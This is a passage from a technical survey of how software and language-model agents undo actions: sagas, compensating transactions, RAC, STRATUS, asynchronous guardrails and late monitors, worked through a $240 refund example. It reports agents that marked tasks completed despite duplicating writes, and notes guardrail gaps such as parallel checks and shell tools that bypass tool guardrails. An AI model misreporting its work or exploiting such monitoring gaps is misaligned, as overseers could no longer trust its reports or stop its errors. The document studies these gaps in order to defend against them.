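Now suppose that a program, instead of the clerk, reads the total at 10:30. The program stops all refunds once the day's total passes $1,200, so when it reads $1,240, it turns a customer away. C2 later corrects the total to $1,000, but the customer has already been refused because of the agent's refund. No correction to the ledger can make this compensation sound. The shop would also have to find the refusal and make up for it.

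Butler and colleagues say the condition can be too restrictive. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz also define weaker versions of it, but sagas don't enforce even those. Garcia-Molina and Salem note that if one step of a parallel saga has read data written by another, the system may compensate for the step that wrote the data without first compensating for the step that read it. A saga's log lists the saga's own steps, so the shop couldn't use it to identify the customer who was turned away.

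### The log and the code behind it

The system needs a log that survives crashes so that it can find out afterward which steps to compensate. AtomicFaaS, which extends a platform for running short functions on demand, writes a record of each outgoing call before forwarding it, then adds the response when it arrives. A compensation may need something from that response, such as a reservation number. Because the record is written first, any call that took effect before a crash has a record, though a recorded call may not have taken effect.

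When a refund may or may not have happened, C1 should request that the payment company reverse that particular refund, or at least look it up before charging the customer. If the refund request never reached the payment company, a C1 that simply charges $240 takes money the customer was never given.

The code for the compensating transactions must also survive a crash. An ordinary rollback needs only the old values in the database's log, but undoing a saga requires running a program for each compensating transaction Ci. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest storing these programs in the database and having a separate background process look for unfinished sagas after a crash.

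Heisterberg and colleagues wrote a trip-booking function with six calls to simulated outside services, then made one call at a time fail, either by refusing it or by killing the function partway through. A handwritten saga inside the function compensated correctly after a refusal, except for a confirmation email that it had already sent. When the function was killed, the saga compensated nothing because its code stopped running too. AtomicFaaS ran the compensations from outside the function and left no effects behind in any test. It added about 1 millisecond per call, but in a test with fast outside services it reduced the sustainable load from 500 to 300 requests per second. The handwritten compensations made the two versions of the function 72% and 66% longer. The reported failures were all in the forward steps, so these tests provide little evidence about what happens when a compensation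 fails.

### Retries and failed compensations

If C1 sends its request and gets no reply, the system can't tell whether the payment company missed the request or carried it out but its reply was lost. The system has to try again, so C1 must be idempotent, or the customer may pay $240 twice. *Resilient Microservices* (2025), a review of 26 studies of recovery in distributed software, concludes that delivering each message exactly once is unrealistic. It recommends saving each outgoing message in the same local transaction as the change it reports, sending it as often as necessary, and having the receiver discard duplicates.

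Making a compensation idempotent can conflict with preserving other people's changes. In the airline example, "set the reservations to 80" is idempotent but erases others' bookings, while "subtract one" preserves them but gives the wrong count if it runs twice. The usual solution is to give the subtraction an identifier, such as "cancellation of booking 5512", and have the database skip any subtraction whose identifier it has already processed.

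Some compensations fail however often the system retries them. The customer may have spent the $240 and have nothing left on the card. Enterprise Integration Patterns describes a similar case in banking, where the account owner withdraws a mistaken credit before the bank reverses it, and the bank has to overdraw the account or try to collect the debt. A bug in the compensation's code also makes every retry fail. Garcia-Molina and Salem describe such a saga as stuck, because the system can neither finish it nor abandon it.

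They offer two remedies. The programmer can supply an alternative compensation that achieves the same result another way, for example by taking the $240 off the customer's next order. If that fails, a person has to step in. They admit that this is inelegant, but the saga holds no locks while it waits, so the repair can take days without blocking other work. Microsoft's *compensating transaction* guide adds that the system's alert should include details about why the step failed.

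### A step that lands after its own compensation

A step can also get stuck without failing, and the same Microsoft guide suggests a timeout for such steps. But a step that hasn't answered in time may still finish later, after the system has compensated for it. arc42's *saga pattern*, a page from a software-architecture project, lists this hazard and gives the example of a charge that goes through after its refund.

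Suppose the refund request for order 17 sits in a queue and the shop's software gives up on it after 30 seconds. C1 asks the payment company to reverse the refund, the company finds no refund to reverse, and C1 ends successfully. At 10:03 the request leaves the queue and the customer receives $240, even though the shop's log shows the saga as fully compensated.

In the algebra, a reversal that arrives before its refund is r° r, which does not cancel, because a compensation removes only an action that came before it. Making both steps idempotent doesn't help, because each ran only once. The payment company could prevent the problem by storing the reversal under the refund's identifier and rejecting the refund when it arrives. If it doesn't, the shop has to check again later whether any refunds it believes it cancelled went through.

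### Sagas that see each other's unfinished work

Because each step commits on its own, other sagas can read its results even though those results may later be undone. Garcia-Molina and Salem describe a saga that takes money out of one account in its first step and pays it into another in its third. If the program keeps the amount only in its own memory between those steps, an audit during the second step finds money missing. They recommend recording the amount in the database as funds in transit, so that the audit can count it.

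arc42 lists three more defences. A saga can mark a record as still in progress (a semantic lock), it can add and subtract instead of overwriting, and it can read a value again just before acting on it. The first would have helped the customer who was turned away. If the ledger had marked the $240 as provisional until 11:00, the program that enforces the daily limit could have left it out or asked a clerk.

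All of these defences require the other programs to cooperate, and someone has to build that cooperation in. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes the problem as still open when several agents work at once, because undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others. The customer is even harder to include, because a provisional mark in the shop's ledger doesn't stop her from spending the money.

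### Where to put an irreversible step

Garcia-Molina and Salem were fairly optimistic that later actions can make up for earlier ones. For example, a second letter can explain the first, and a stop-payment order can block a cheque. They conceded that a transaction that fires a missile may have no compensation, but a saga can still include such a step if the programmer puts it in the right place.

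Microsoft's guide to sagas puts the compensable steps first, then the pivot, which is the point of no return, and then only steps that the system can retry until they succeed. An irreversible step can serve as the pivot. If it came earlier, a later step might fail permanently, and the saga could neither undo the irreversible step nor complete the failed one.

This means order 17's refund, which the payment company might refuse, should come before the email. The ledger entry and the ticket can come before or after the email, as long as retrying them always works eventually. In Heisterberg and colleagues' handwritten saga, another call followed the email that leaked, so the programmer could probably have prevented the leak by sending the email last.

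When a function tries to send an email, AtomicFaaS automatically holds the message and sends it only after the function has succeeded. The function gets a placeholder reply, so it can't use the real one. If a held message still fails after several retries, the platform compensates the other steps, but it can't recall messages it has already delivered.

Sending the email last protects the shop only if another step fails, and on order 17 no step fails. Even if the agent sends the email at 10:05, after every other step has succeeded, the customer will have read it by the time the monitor reports the violation at 11:00. For rule A, the point of no return has to come after the final verdict, so the email must wait until a supervisor has approved the refund.

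## How language-model agents choose and run compensating actions

A programmer writing a saga knows its steps in advance and can write a compensation for each one. An agent picks each call after reading the result of the last, so nobody knows the steps until it has taken them. To settle the complaint about order 17, it might have sent a replacement, offered store credit or refunded only the shipping. With 20 tools, there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five calls (20⁵), ignoring their arguments.

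A developer can specify one compensation per tool, such as a cancellation tool for a booking tool. But nobody can write the whole recovery path in advance, because it depends on which calls the agent makes, their order, and what those calls return. To cancel a flight, for instance, the software needs the booking reference that the airline returned. Some designs have the agent itself work out the recovery path, while others use a model that plans the task beforehand or a separate program that reads a log of the calls.

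### Leaving the undo to the agent

In the simplest design, the framework that runs the agent adds each error message to the text the model reads, and the model decides what to do about it. Developers can add recovery instructions and examples to the prompt. The agent can fit the remedy to the case, for example by telling a customer exactly what was wrong in an earlier email. However, the model has to work out what it has already done from a text that grows with every failed attempt. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes mistakes more likely in complex tasks.

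The agent may also be wrong about the current state of the records. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office software whose data changed during the task. In a clinic-booking task, the location of a session changed after Claude Opus 5 had read it. The model succeeded in 0 of 16 runs when the software showed nothing extra before the booking, in 2 of 16 when it showed a reminder and a link to the record, and in 15 of 16 when it showed the current location. But on insurance claims, the same model checked the record again unprompted and succeeded in all 10 runs. These tests did not involve undoing actions, but they are a reason to show an agent the current values before it tries to undo something.

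An improvised undo can also break a rule. If the shop forbids deleting ledger entries, an agent that corrected the refund by deleting its entry and writing a new one would commit a second violation. The monitor therefore has to check compensating calls too.

### Planning compensations before acting

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas, in which each operation has its own compensation, to teams of language-model agents. The system also stores the application's data, each operation's inputs and outputs, the model's reasons, and a graph of dependencies. An entry (oi, oj, cij) in the graph means that operation oj depends on oi under the condition cij. For example, a hotel booking might depend on a flight landing before the hotel's check-in closes. If the airline moves the flight to the next morning, the system can follow the graph to the hotel booking and leave an unrelated museum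 ticket alone. Separate agents with short, focused inputs check the work, because Chang and Geng doubt that a model can reliably find its own mistakes.

In the system Perera and colleagues describe, a model drafts a plan and revises it until it meets the requirements, and a person checks it. A model then turns the plan into a program that includes the compensations, so a person can inspect the recovery path before the agent changes anything. But the plan covers only failures that somebody foresaw, and any other failure sends the system back to planning. A model also picks the compensations and their inputs, so the person has to notice if the plan pairs a refund with the wrong charge.

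### Replaying a log of what happened

Perera and colleagues built RAC for agents whose plans change as they go. The agent works as usual, while RAC records its calls and takes over when one fails. An interceptor sits between the agent and its tools and does the following for every call:

1. It writes the call to a persistent log with the status "pending".
2. It runs the tool.
3. If the tool returns normally, it stores the result, marks the call "completed" and looks for errors that the developer has described in a prompt.
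4. If the tool returns an error, it marks the call "failed", starts the failure handler and adds the handler's report to the text the model reads.

The failure handler waits and retries, unless the error code or a language model indicates that the error is permanent. If retrying doesn't work, the handler queries a language model for another tool to do the same job. If that fails too, the handler compensates for everything the agent has done. Perera and colleagues call this a rollback, although it consists of new actions and does not restore a saved state.

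RAC rebuilds a graph of the completed calls from the log and sorts them so that each call comes before the calls it depended on. For each call in that order, it finds the compensating tool, works out the inputs, runs the tool and marks the call "compensated". In the published pseudocode, a failed compensation ends the loop and produces an error report for the user. On order 17, a failed correction to the ledger would therefore leave the $240 refund in place, because the new charge that would reverse it comes last.

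RAC looks for the compensating tool in the developer's settings for the agent framework and in the tool's MCP definition. The paper gives both possible orders for checking these two sources. If neither names a tool, RAC queries a language model. Perera and colleagues propose a new MCP annotation, x-compensation-tool, which names another tool on the same server. This would supply some of the information that the standard MCP hints lack.

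The compensating tool also needs inputs, such as the confirmation number from a booking. If the developer has not specified where to find them, a language model picks them from the logged inputs and results. Perera and colleagues describe RAC as deterministic, which is true of the log and the order in which it undoes actions. But in most of their tests, a language model chose the compensations and their inputs, a dependence they criticise in SagaLLM.

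If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a print command, which cannot be undone and would disrupt normal work if it raised an error every time. But the same rule applies to the email on order 17. Unless someone has registered a correction email as its compensation, RAC skips the email and can report a successful rollback while the customer still has a message that is no longer true. Waghmare and Sufi's rule of treating an unlabelled tool as irreversible is safer here, though it would interrupt the agent more often. Perera and colleagues leave other solutions, such as letting the user decide, to future work.

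RAC also needs a trigger. Every call on order 17 succeeds, so the failure handler never starts. The developer's own error checks can also start a rollback, and a shop could probably connect its monitor to those checks. Perera and colleagues tested only disruptions during the agent's work.

### How RAC performed

Perera and colleagues compared a plain agent built with the LangGraph framework, the same agent with recovery instructions in its prompt, SagaLLM, and RAC. They ran each problem three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of one million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

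On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, RAC and SagaLLM succeeded about equally often. Both scored 97% on airline tasks. RAC scored 100% on retail and 99% on telecom, and SagaLLM scored 98% and 100%. The plain agent scored 82% on airline, 90% on retail and 45% on telecom. An agent also counted as successful if it declined a task without leaving side effects. In telecom, the only domain where the benchmark itself reports completion, RAC completed 99% of runs and SagaLLM only 2%. RAC used more tokens there, 176,000 against 100,000. These scores don't show how much of RAC's lead over the plain agent came from compensation and how much from retries.

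The second benchmark, REALM-Bench, consists of planning and scheduling problems. On five tasks whose descriptions mention the possible failures, the plain agent passed every run, so a recovery system could not improve the success rate. The plain agent used 3,000 to 24,000 tokens per task, compared with 9,000 to 33,000 for RAC and 52,000 to 250,000 for SagaLLM. RAC's success rate on one of these tasks is unclear because the paper reports 3 of 3 in one place and 1 of 3 in another.

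Three tasks that Perera and colleagues added are more informative, with failures that the prompt does not mention. In two, machines in a schedule break down, either temporarily or permanently. In the third, the agent must book flights for three people one at a time. The last booking is designed to fail, and the agent must then cancel the first two. Perera and colleagues also ran these tasks with GPT-5.4, a stronger reasoning model.

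| Task | Model | Plain agent | With recovery prompt | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdown | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| Temporary breakdown | GPT-5.4 | 0/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| Permanent breakdown | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0/3 | 0/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Permanent breakdown | GPT-5.4 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 |
| Group booking | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0/3 | 0/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
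| Group booking | GPT-5.4 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |

The group booking is the task that requires real undoing, and RAC passed only 2 of 6 runs. With Gemini, it recorded 15 compensations (apparently the average per run) where two cancellations would have been enough, perhaps because the agent kept making new bookings after each rollback. On the permanent breakdown, RAC passed every run with Gemini without compensating for anything, so its good results on the breakdown tasks seem to come mostly from retrying and from telling the model clearly what went wrong. With GPT-5.4, a recovery prompt did as well as RAC on all three added tasks.

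Three runs per task are too few to rank the systems. If RAC and the prompted agent were equally good at the group booking with Gemini, and two of their six combined runs succeeded, RAC would have both successes by chance one time in five.

The comparison with SagaLLM is also limited because Perera and colleagues tested a modified version. They could not get the published code to work and received no reply from its developers, so they implemented the start of its second phase, changed the prompts and repaired errors in the programs it generated. The developers might have fixed it differently. One additional run still illustrates the danger of replanning. Without the limits on tokens and planning rounds, the modified SagaLLM replanned ten times on the permanent breakdown, used 5 million tokens and ran 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it declined the task.

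### Undoing a failed attempt before the next one

RAC undoes an agent's work after its other remedies have failed. An undo can also give the agent a clean start for another attempt. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows this for agents that repair faults in cloud systems. A mitigation agent tries a repair, and a separate undo agent reverses it if the system gets worse.

STRATUS saves the state before each attempt, s_pre, and the mitigation agent then runs at most 20 commands. Afterwards, STRATUS scores the severity of the new state, s_post, with the formula

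µ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

where the weights are positive. It keeps the repair if µ(s_post) ≤ µ(s_pre) and otherwise undoes it. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo returns it to 15.

Chen and colleagues prove that the severity score after any finished repair attempt is never higher than it was before the first attempt, because a repair that STRATUS keeps doesn't raise the score and undoing a repair restores the old one. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that the undo restores the saved state exactly, and that the score reflects new problems promptly. If an alert takes an hour to appear, STRATUS may already have accepted the repair that caused it. The proof also doesn't cover the time during an attempt, when the severity may rise and users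 of the service may notice.

To keep the undo exact, STRATUS refuses any action that cannot be undone, or replaces it with one that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The undo agent needs no intelligence, since it only reverses a stack of recorded changes, starting with the latest. This is possible because cloud platforms such as Kubernetes keep a description of each component's intended state and adjust the component to match, so restoring the old description usually restores the component. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that data inside applications and dealings with outside parties may need more elaborate compensation.

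STRATUS, using GPT-4o, solved nine of 13 repair problems when it undid failed attempts before retrying. It solved three when it retried without undoing them, and two when it did not retry. The sample is small, but the gap between nine and three suggests that failed repairs made the next attempt harder. This is good evidence for undoing changes to a system that the operator controls, but it provides little evidence about refunds and emails.

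### When nobody knows whether a call took effect

All these designs have trouble with a call that never gets an answer. Suppose the refund request on order 17 times out. The payment company may never have received it, may have paid, or may still have it in a queue. If the company has paid, RAC's automatic retry could refund the customer twice. If the retries also time out, the log marks the call as failed, and RAC's rollback would probably miss the refund because it works through the completed calls.

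*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested this case by letting a service carry out a call and then dropping its reply. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, software that resent the call after any error duplicated an effect in 65.6% of trials. In a further test with two models, every service recognised and ignored repeated requests. The agents recovered in 97.2% of the trials they could complete without a fault, and no effect occurred twice. The comparison leaves out compensating actions, so it doesn't show whether the agents could have repaired the duplicates afterwards.

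A model that decides whether to resend a request can do better than an automatic retry, but only if it can find out whether the first request succeeded. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in 25,930 episodes with simulated services. When only the reply was lost and a lookup could reveal the outcome, the strongest models duplicated a write in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before resending. When the request was still on its way, the lookup found nothing, and the same models duplicated the write in 56% of episodes.

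Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this second case. Let T be the longest time an agent takes to finish the task after a timeout, and λ the delay before a new effect shows up in a lookup. Suppose the original request was either lost or delayed so that it takes effect more than T + λ after the timeout. Every lookup the agent makes before it resends gives the same answer either way. An agent that always completes the task when the request was lost must resend within time T, so it also resends when the request was delayed, and both requests then take effect. The proof covers any write that is not idempotent, so it also applies to a compensating charge.

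If the service guarantees that every request settles within a time Δ, the agent can wait Δ + λ and then check the outcome. Otherwise, every retry has to carry the same identifier (an idempotency key) as the first request, so the service can ignore duplicates. When Li changed the services so that every write accepted a key, agents used one in 98% of episodes, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

Agents do not reliably notice when an action needs compensating. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, Li's agents reported the task as completed. Agents may also stop without checking the outcome. According to *AGIBenchmark* (2026), agents made neither a successful check nor a successful retry in 235 of 310 episodes with an uncertain outcome. Among those 235, they reached the goal in 52 of the 119 episodes where the action had gone through and in none of the 116 where it had not. A benchmark that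 simulates only lost replies, where the action has always gone through, would therefore count some agents as successful even though they had not confirmed the outcome.

### Choosing a safe next step under uncertainty

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping a list of every state that fits the evidence so far. Before the agent looks something up, writes, waits, compensates or hands the task to a person, the software checks the step against every state on the list and blocks it if it would cause a new violation in any of them, however unlikely that state is.

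After the timeout on order 17, the list contains three states: lost, paid and queued. Suppose an up-to-date lookup at 10:01 shows no refund, which rules out "paid". Resending without a key is still unsafe, because the customer would get two refunds if the first request is queued. Charging the customer $240 as compensation is also unsafe, because if the request was lost, the customer never received that money. If the payment company guarantees that requests settle within ten minutes, the agent can wait and check again after 10:10. Another empty lookup would leave only "lost", and the agent could safely resend. Without such a guarantee, the agent may have to hand the refund to a person.

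Compensations go through the same check. The software allows one only if the original effect is reversible and no later step that depends on that effect has taken effect or is still pending. A compensation that times out adds new possible states to the list. The task counts as complete only when every state on the list meets the goal and will still meet it after all pending requests have taken effect.

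Zhu and colleagues tested this on 37 simulated cases. Their planner, which searches up to six decisions ahead, completed 28 of them with certainty. Three simpler strategies, including one that follows fixed rules for checking and waiting, also completed 28 under the same safety check. The planner saved a few simulated fees but took 9.5 seconds of computation in total, compared with about 0.14 seconds for each simpler strategy.

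Next, they gave the decisions to two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and glm-4.7-flash, which saw either the evidence alone or the evidence and the planner's recommended next step. The models completed 30 of 58 episodes with certainty when they saw the recommendation, and 9 of 58 when they didn't. The software blocked 123 unsafe proposals with the recommendation and 317 without it. The models evidently struggled to turn the evidence into a safe next step. But Zhu and colleagues did not test advice from the simple rules, which might have helped just as much.

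The main weakness is that the safety check relies on a complete list of possible states. Zhu and colleagues gave the software a full description of how each simulated service might behave, including the possible outcomes of later attempts, but a real payment company is unlikely to publish anything so detailed. If the description leaves out something the company's system does, the check may approve a step that pays or charges the customer twice.

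## Deciding which actions to undo when a monitor reports late

Most of the recovery designs above start from a failed step. But every call on order 17 succeeds, and the monitor reports the violation after the agent has taken further steps, some of which may be fine. Suppose the customer also mentioned that she had moved, and the agent updated her address at 10:03. If the refund was wrong, the shop should reverse it and correct the ledger but keep the new address.

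### Checks that run beside the agent

A product may allow late reports by default. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, an input guardrail checks the user's request, often with a second, cheaper model, and can stop the run. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the SDK runs this check alongside the agent unless the developer sets `runInParallel` to false. This saves time, but the agent may already have called tools by the time the check finds a problem.

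Suppose the shop uses an input guardrail to catch fraudulent complaints. The check takes eight seconds, and the agent sends the refund after five. When the guardrail trips, the SDK raises an error and halts the run. This stops the agent from sending the email but does not reverse the refund. It may also stop the agent from recording the $240 refund in the ledger.

Other guardrails in the SDK can be late too. An output guardrail checks the agent's final answer, after the tools have run. A tool guardrail can run before a call and block it, or run afterwards and replace the result with a rejection message. If it runs afterwards, the refund still stands, and the agent might conclude from the message that the refund failed and try again. Some built-in tools, including the one that runs shell commands, bypass tool guardrails.

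OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends making the agent wait for the check when starting the agent first would be too costly or risky, and putting checks next to the tool that has the side effect. Amazon Bedrock offers a similar choice for text. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes an asynchronous mode in which users receive each piece of a response before the scan finishes. Once the scan finds inappropriate content, the service blocks later pieces, but users have already seen the earlier ones. Stopping a run limits further damage, but the shop still needs a way to choose which earlier actions to undo.

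### Undoing what the monitor had not yet read

Colombo and colleagues proposed a simple rule for this in 2010, which they call compensation-aware monitoring. The system writes each event to a buffer and carries on, while the monitor reads the buffer at its own pace. The scheme has four steps:

1. When the system acts, it adds the event to the end of the buffer.
2. The monitor removes the oldest event and checks it.
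3. If that event completes a violation, the monitor tells the system to stop.
4. The system compensates the events still in the buffer, starting with the newest.

The buffer holds exactly the actions that the system took after the violating event, so nobody has to work out which ones to undo.

Take rule B, which forbids a second refund on the same order, and suppose a clerk had already refunded order 17. The monitor reads its first batch at 10:10. Write r for the agent's refund, l for the ledger entry, m for the message to the customer, u for the address update and t for closing the ticket. The monitor reads r and reports a violation, with l, m, u and t still in the buffer. The full sequence of actions is then

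r l m u t t° u° m° l°

where ° marks a compensation. If each compensation cancels its action, as in the algebra for sagas, only r remains.

Colombo and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Let Sync(S, M) be the set of action sequences that system S can produce when it waits for monitor M after every event, and Comp(S, M) the set it can produce with the buffer and compensations. The theorem states that

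Sync(S, M) =c Comp(S, M)

where =c means that the two sets match once every adjacent pair of an action and its compensation has cancelled. In one direction the proof is easy, because a buffered monitor may happen to read every event immediately and so reproduce any synchronous run. For the other direction, they show that a run that ends in a violation has the form w₁ w₂ w₂°, where w₁ ends with the violating event and w₂ contains everything after it. The last two parts cancel, leaving w₁, at which point a synchronous monitor would also have stopped the system.

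The theorem assumes that every action has its own compensation and, like the algebra, that each compensation is perfect. It also compares runs only when the buffer is empty, so it doesn't cover what the customer does between reading the email and receiving the correction. The monitor can request compensation only for actions that the system has logged.

"Synchronous" also has a weaker meaning here than for Ferrando's gate, which checks a call before releasing it. In this model, the system stops after the violating event has happened. *Safer asynchronous runtime monitoring using compensations* (Colombo, Pace and Abela, 2012), the later journal version, therefore describes the restored state as the one just after the anomaly.

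### Switching between waiting and running ahead

A system can stop waiting for the monitor at any moment, and it can start waiting again once the monitor has emptied the buffer. Colombo and colleagues prove that switching between these modes does not change the set of possible action sequences. In principle, a system could switch back and forth forever without doing any work, so the designer has to rule that out.

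They suggest switching according to the load on the system, the operator's trust in the parties, or the amount of money involved. The shop might wait for the monitor on refunds above $200 and let the agent act without waiting on smaller ones. This would leave fewer actions to compensate under rule B, but it would not help with rule A, because even a synchronous monitor has no final verdict until 11:00.

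### The EntroPay study

Colombo and colleagues tested the approach on EntroPay, a prepaid payment service whose users load money onto virtual or plastic cards. They used a database of 300,000 users and about a million cards. For security reasons they could not make EntroPay wait for the monitor, so the monitor read the service's log. EntroPay was unusually convenient for the test because it already had compensations for its transactions.

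The monitor checked four kinds of rule. Users had to be in the right state for an operation, such as being logged in. Accounts had to be frozen after six months without activity. Users needed the right permissions for certain transactions, and limits applied to how often and how much they could spend. The monitor tracked each user or card separately, so a violation by one user did not lead to compensations for other users.

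In the study of a large payment system, the monitor found active users who should have been frozen and users who had exceeded their spending limits, and it could identify the actions to undo. It also found that some logs were missing, which matters because the monitor cannot undo actions that were not logged. Colombo and colleagues do not report how many violations the monitor found, how late the reports were or how many compensations succeeded. They suggest that the system could notify an operator instead of acting automatically.

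For EntroPay, they also compensate more than the formal rule would. They compensate the excess transactions when a user exceeds a limit, and they compensate any transfer made without logging in. The four steps above would leave the first offending transaction in place.

### What the rule does to order 17

For rule B, the buffer rule reopens the ticket, restores the customer's old address, emails a correction and reverses the ledger entry, but leaves the second refund in place. The customer still has the extra $240, which the ledger no longer shows, and her next parcel will go to her old home. The theorem holds because a synchronous monitor would have stopped the agent in this same state, but the shop still has to reverse the refund and restore the new address.

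The violation of rule A is complete when 11:00 passes. If the monitor reports it immediately, the agent has done nothing since, so the buffer is empty and the system compensates nothing. If the monitor reports at 11:15, the buffer may hold refunds that the agent has made since then on orders 18 and 19. With a single buffer for the whole shop, the system would undo those refunds and leave the one on order 17. Monitoring each order separately, as in the EntroPay study, avoids that mistake, but the system would still not undo the refund on order 17.

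| Action | Buffer rule, rule B | Buffer rule, rule A | What the shop needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $240 | Leaves it | Leaves it | Reverse it |
| Write the ledger | Corrects it | Leaves it | Correct it |
| Email the customer | Sends a correction | Leaves it | Send a correction |
| Update the address | Restores the old one | Leaves it | Keep the new one |
| Close the ticket | Reopens it | Leaves it | Reopen it |

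Deadlines do not always cause this problem. If an EntroPay account should have been frozen after six months, the offending actions are those the user takes after the deadline, so undoing later actions makes sense. Under rule A, however, missing the deadline makes an earlier action wrong.

In *Programming Compensations for System-Monitor Synchronisation*, Colombo and Pace acknowledge that their original scheme cannot undo anything before the point of violation. For example, a fraud may become apparent only at the third suspicious money transfer, when the operator would want to reverse the first two as well. They therefore add a compensation manager, a program that follows the system's events and builds a list of compensations according to instructions for each kind of violation. For an exceeded loading limit, it collects compensations only for loads made after the violation. For fraud, it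 collects them for everything the user did in the session, regardless of when the monitor detected the problem.

The manager can also choose a remedy that suits the violation. It reverses an excessive load, but if the violation may be fraud, it freezes the card and leaves the money there, because investigators may need it. *Monitor-Oriented Compensation Programming Through Compensating Automata* (Colombo and Pace, 2013) formally defines this method and adds further cases. For example, once a supplier has shipped goods, cancelling the transport no longer makes sense, so the manager replaces that compensation with a return shipment.

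This could handle the refund on order 17 if the programmer wrote suitable instructions for rule A. But an agent's steps vary from one complaint to the next, so the programmer cannot list in advance everything that might depend on a refund. A more general method has to find the responsible action and then trace its consequences.

### Tracing a violation back to an action

With an explicit rule, the monitor can record the responsible call in advance. When the agent makes the refund at 10:00, the monitor opens an obligation for order 17 and stores the refund's identifier with it. If the obligation is still open when the timer expires at 11:00, the monitor can use the identifier to find the refund. For rule B, the monitor can store the identifiers of both refunds. The second refund broke the rule, but if the shop finds that the clerk entered the wrong order number on the first, it should reverse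 the first instead.

Finding out why the agent made the refund is harder. The agent may have saved a note in an earlier session that refunds below $300 need no approval. The shop can reverse the refund without knowing about the note, but the same note may have led to bad refunds on other orders.

*CausalFlow* (2026) tests a suspected cause by replacing a step in a failed run, re-executing every later step and checking whether the task now succeeds. This gives direct evidence about the cause, but re-executing the later steps on order 17 would pay the customer again. To avoid this, the shop would need to run the test on realistic copies of the payment service and its other systems.

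*SIRCA* (2026) works from the existing trace and starts with a user's complaint, which may concern an error made many steps earlier. It builds a graph in which links show how an error could have passed from one step to another. Each link e has a weight w(e), and the score of a possible cause v is that of its best path π to the complaint:

P(v) = max over π of (product of w(e) along π)^(1/|π|)

Here |π| is the length of the path, so the formula takes the geometric mean of the weights. A path with two links of 0.9 and 0.4 scores √0.36 = 0.6, higher than a single link of 0.5. Without the root, the longer path would score 0.36, below the single link. If the graph contains no path from a suspected step, *SIRCA* marks the step as a weak candidate but does not rule it out.

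The graph can also include actions that the agent should have taken but didn't. This is useful for rule A, where the fault might be the refund itself or the agent's failure to request an approval. A possible remedy is to charge the customer again in the first case and to ask the supervisor for approval now in the second. A late approval would not satisfy rule A, but the shop might accept it as a reason to let a deserved refund stand.

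These methods can score well when the problem is clearly defined. *AgentTrace* (2026) traces a causal graph backwards from a known error, and its first choice was the right step in 90.0% to 96.1% of cases, depending on the domain (92.2% in customer service). The paper also analyses 173 mistakes by a language model given the trace and the location of the error. In 47.4% of them, the model picked the step where the error appeared instead of the step that caused it. The buffer rule goes wrong on rule A for much the same reason.

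Real failures may not have such a clear cause. *ReCast* (2026) used three strong language models to identify the responsible step in each of 1,496 failed runs. Their valid answers were unanimous in 766 runs and two of the three agreed in another 346, leaving 384 for people to review. These figures don't measure how often the models found the true cause, because even unanimous models can be wrong.

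Acting on a wrong diagnosis can cause new harm. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests how agents respond when someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. In one task, the agent may reverse a valid bank transfer and send the money to an unverified account. In another, misleading notes make an unrelated calendar overlap look like proof of a double booking, and cancelling the event can lead to further harmful changes. Before charging the customer $240, the shop should check the diagnosis against the payment company's records rather than rely on the agent agreeing that it made a mistake.

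### Undoing an action and what relied on it

Once the shop has identified the refund as the fault, it has to find what else depended on it. Security researchers faced the same problem with computer break-ins. An administrator may discover an attack weeks late, after legitimate users have done a lot of work on the same machine. Restoring an old backup would remove the legitimate users' work along with the attacker's changes.

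Retro, a system by Kim, Wang and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, tries to produce the state the machine would have been in without the attack. During normal use, it takes periodic copies of the file system and records which programs read and changed which files. After an attack, the administrator follows these records back to the action that started it. Retro then does the following:

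1. It restores the files that the action changed and treats the action as if it had done nothing.
2. It finds later actions that used those files.
3. It checks whether their inputs are now different in a way that matters.
4. If so, it restores what those actions changed, runs them again with the corrected inputs, and repeats the search from there.

The check in the third step avoids many repairs. If an attacker adds an account to a password file, every later login reads the changed file, but each user's login depends only on that user's own entry, so Retro can leave existing users' sessions alone. After one real attack, in which the intruder changed the administrator's password, Retro had to repair one process with this check and 430 without it.

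The same method could find a customer that a saga's log would miss, such as the one the shop turned away at 10:30 because the agent's refund had pushed the day's total past the limit. If the shop removes the refund from the history and repeats the check, the program reads a total of $1,000 instead of $1,240 and accepts the request, so the shop owes that customer a remedy. The address update comes out the same with or without the refund, so it can stay.

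Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attack scenarios, and it repaired all of them. Six needed no help from a person, two needed someone to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and two needed a user to repeat some work by hand. On a website for submitting conference papers, recording the history slowed the system by 35% and produced about 4 GB of logs a day. Retro can only undo an attack if the relevant logs still exist, so the shop has to keep its records for longer than the longest detection lag it expects.

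Some effects leave the machine. If a repair changes what a user would have seen on the screen, Retro compensates by sending the user a comparison of the old and new output. Where Retro has no compensating action, it pauses and prompts the administrator to decide what to do.

### Repairing the past without finding the culprit

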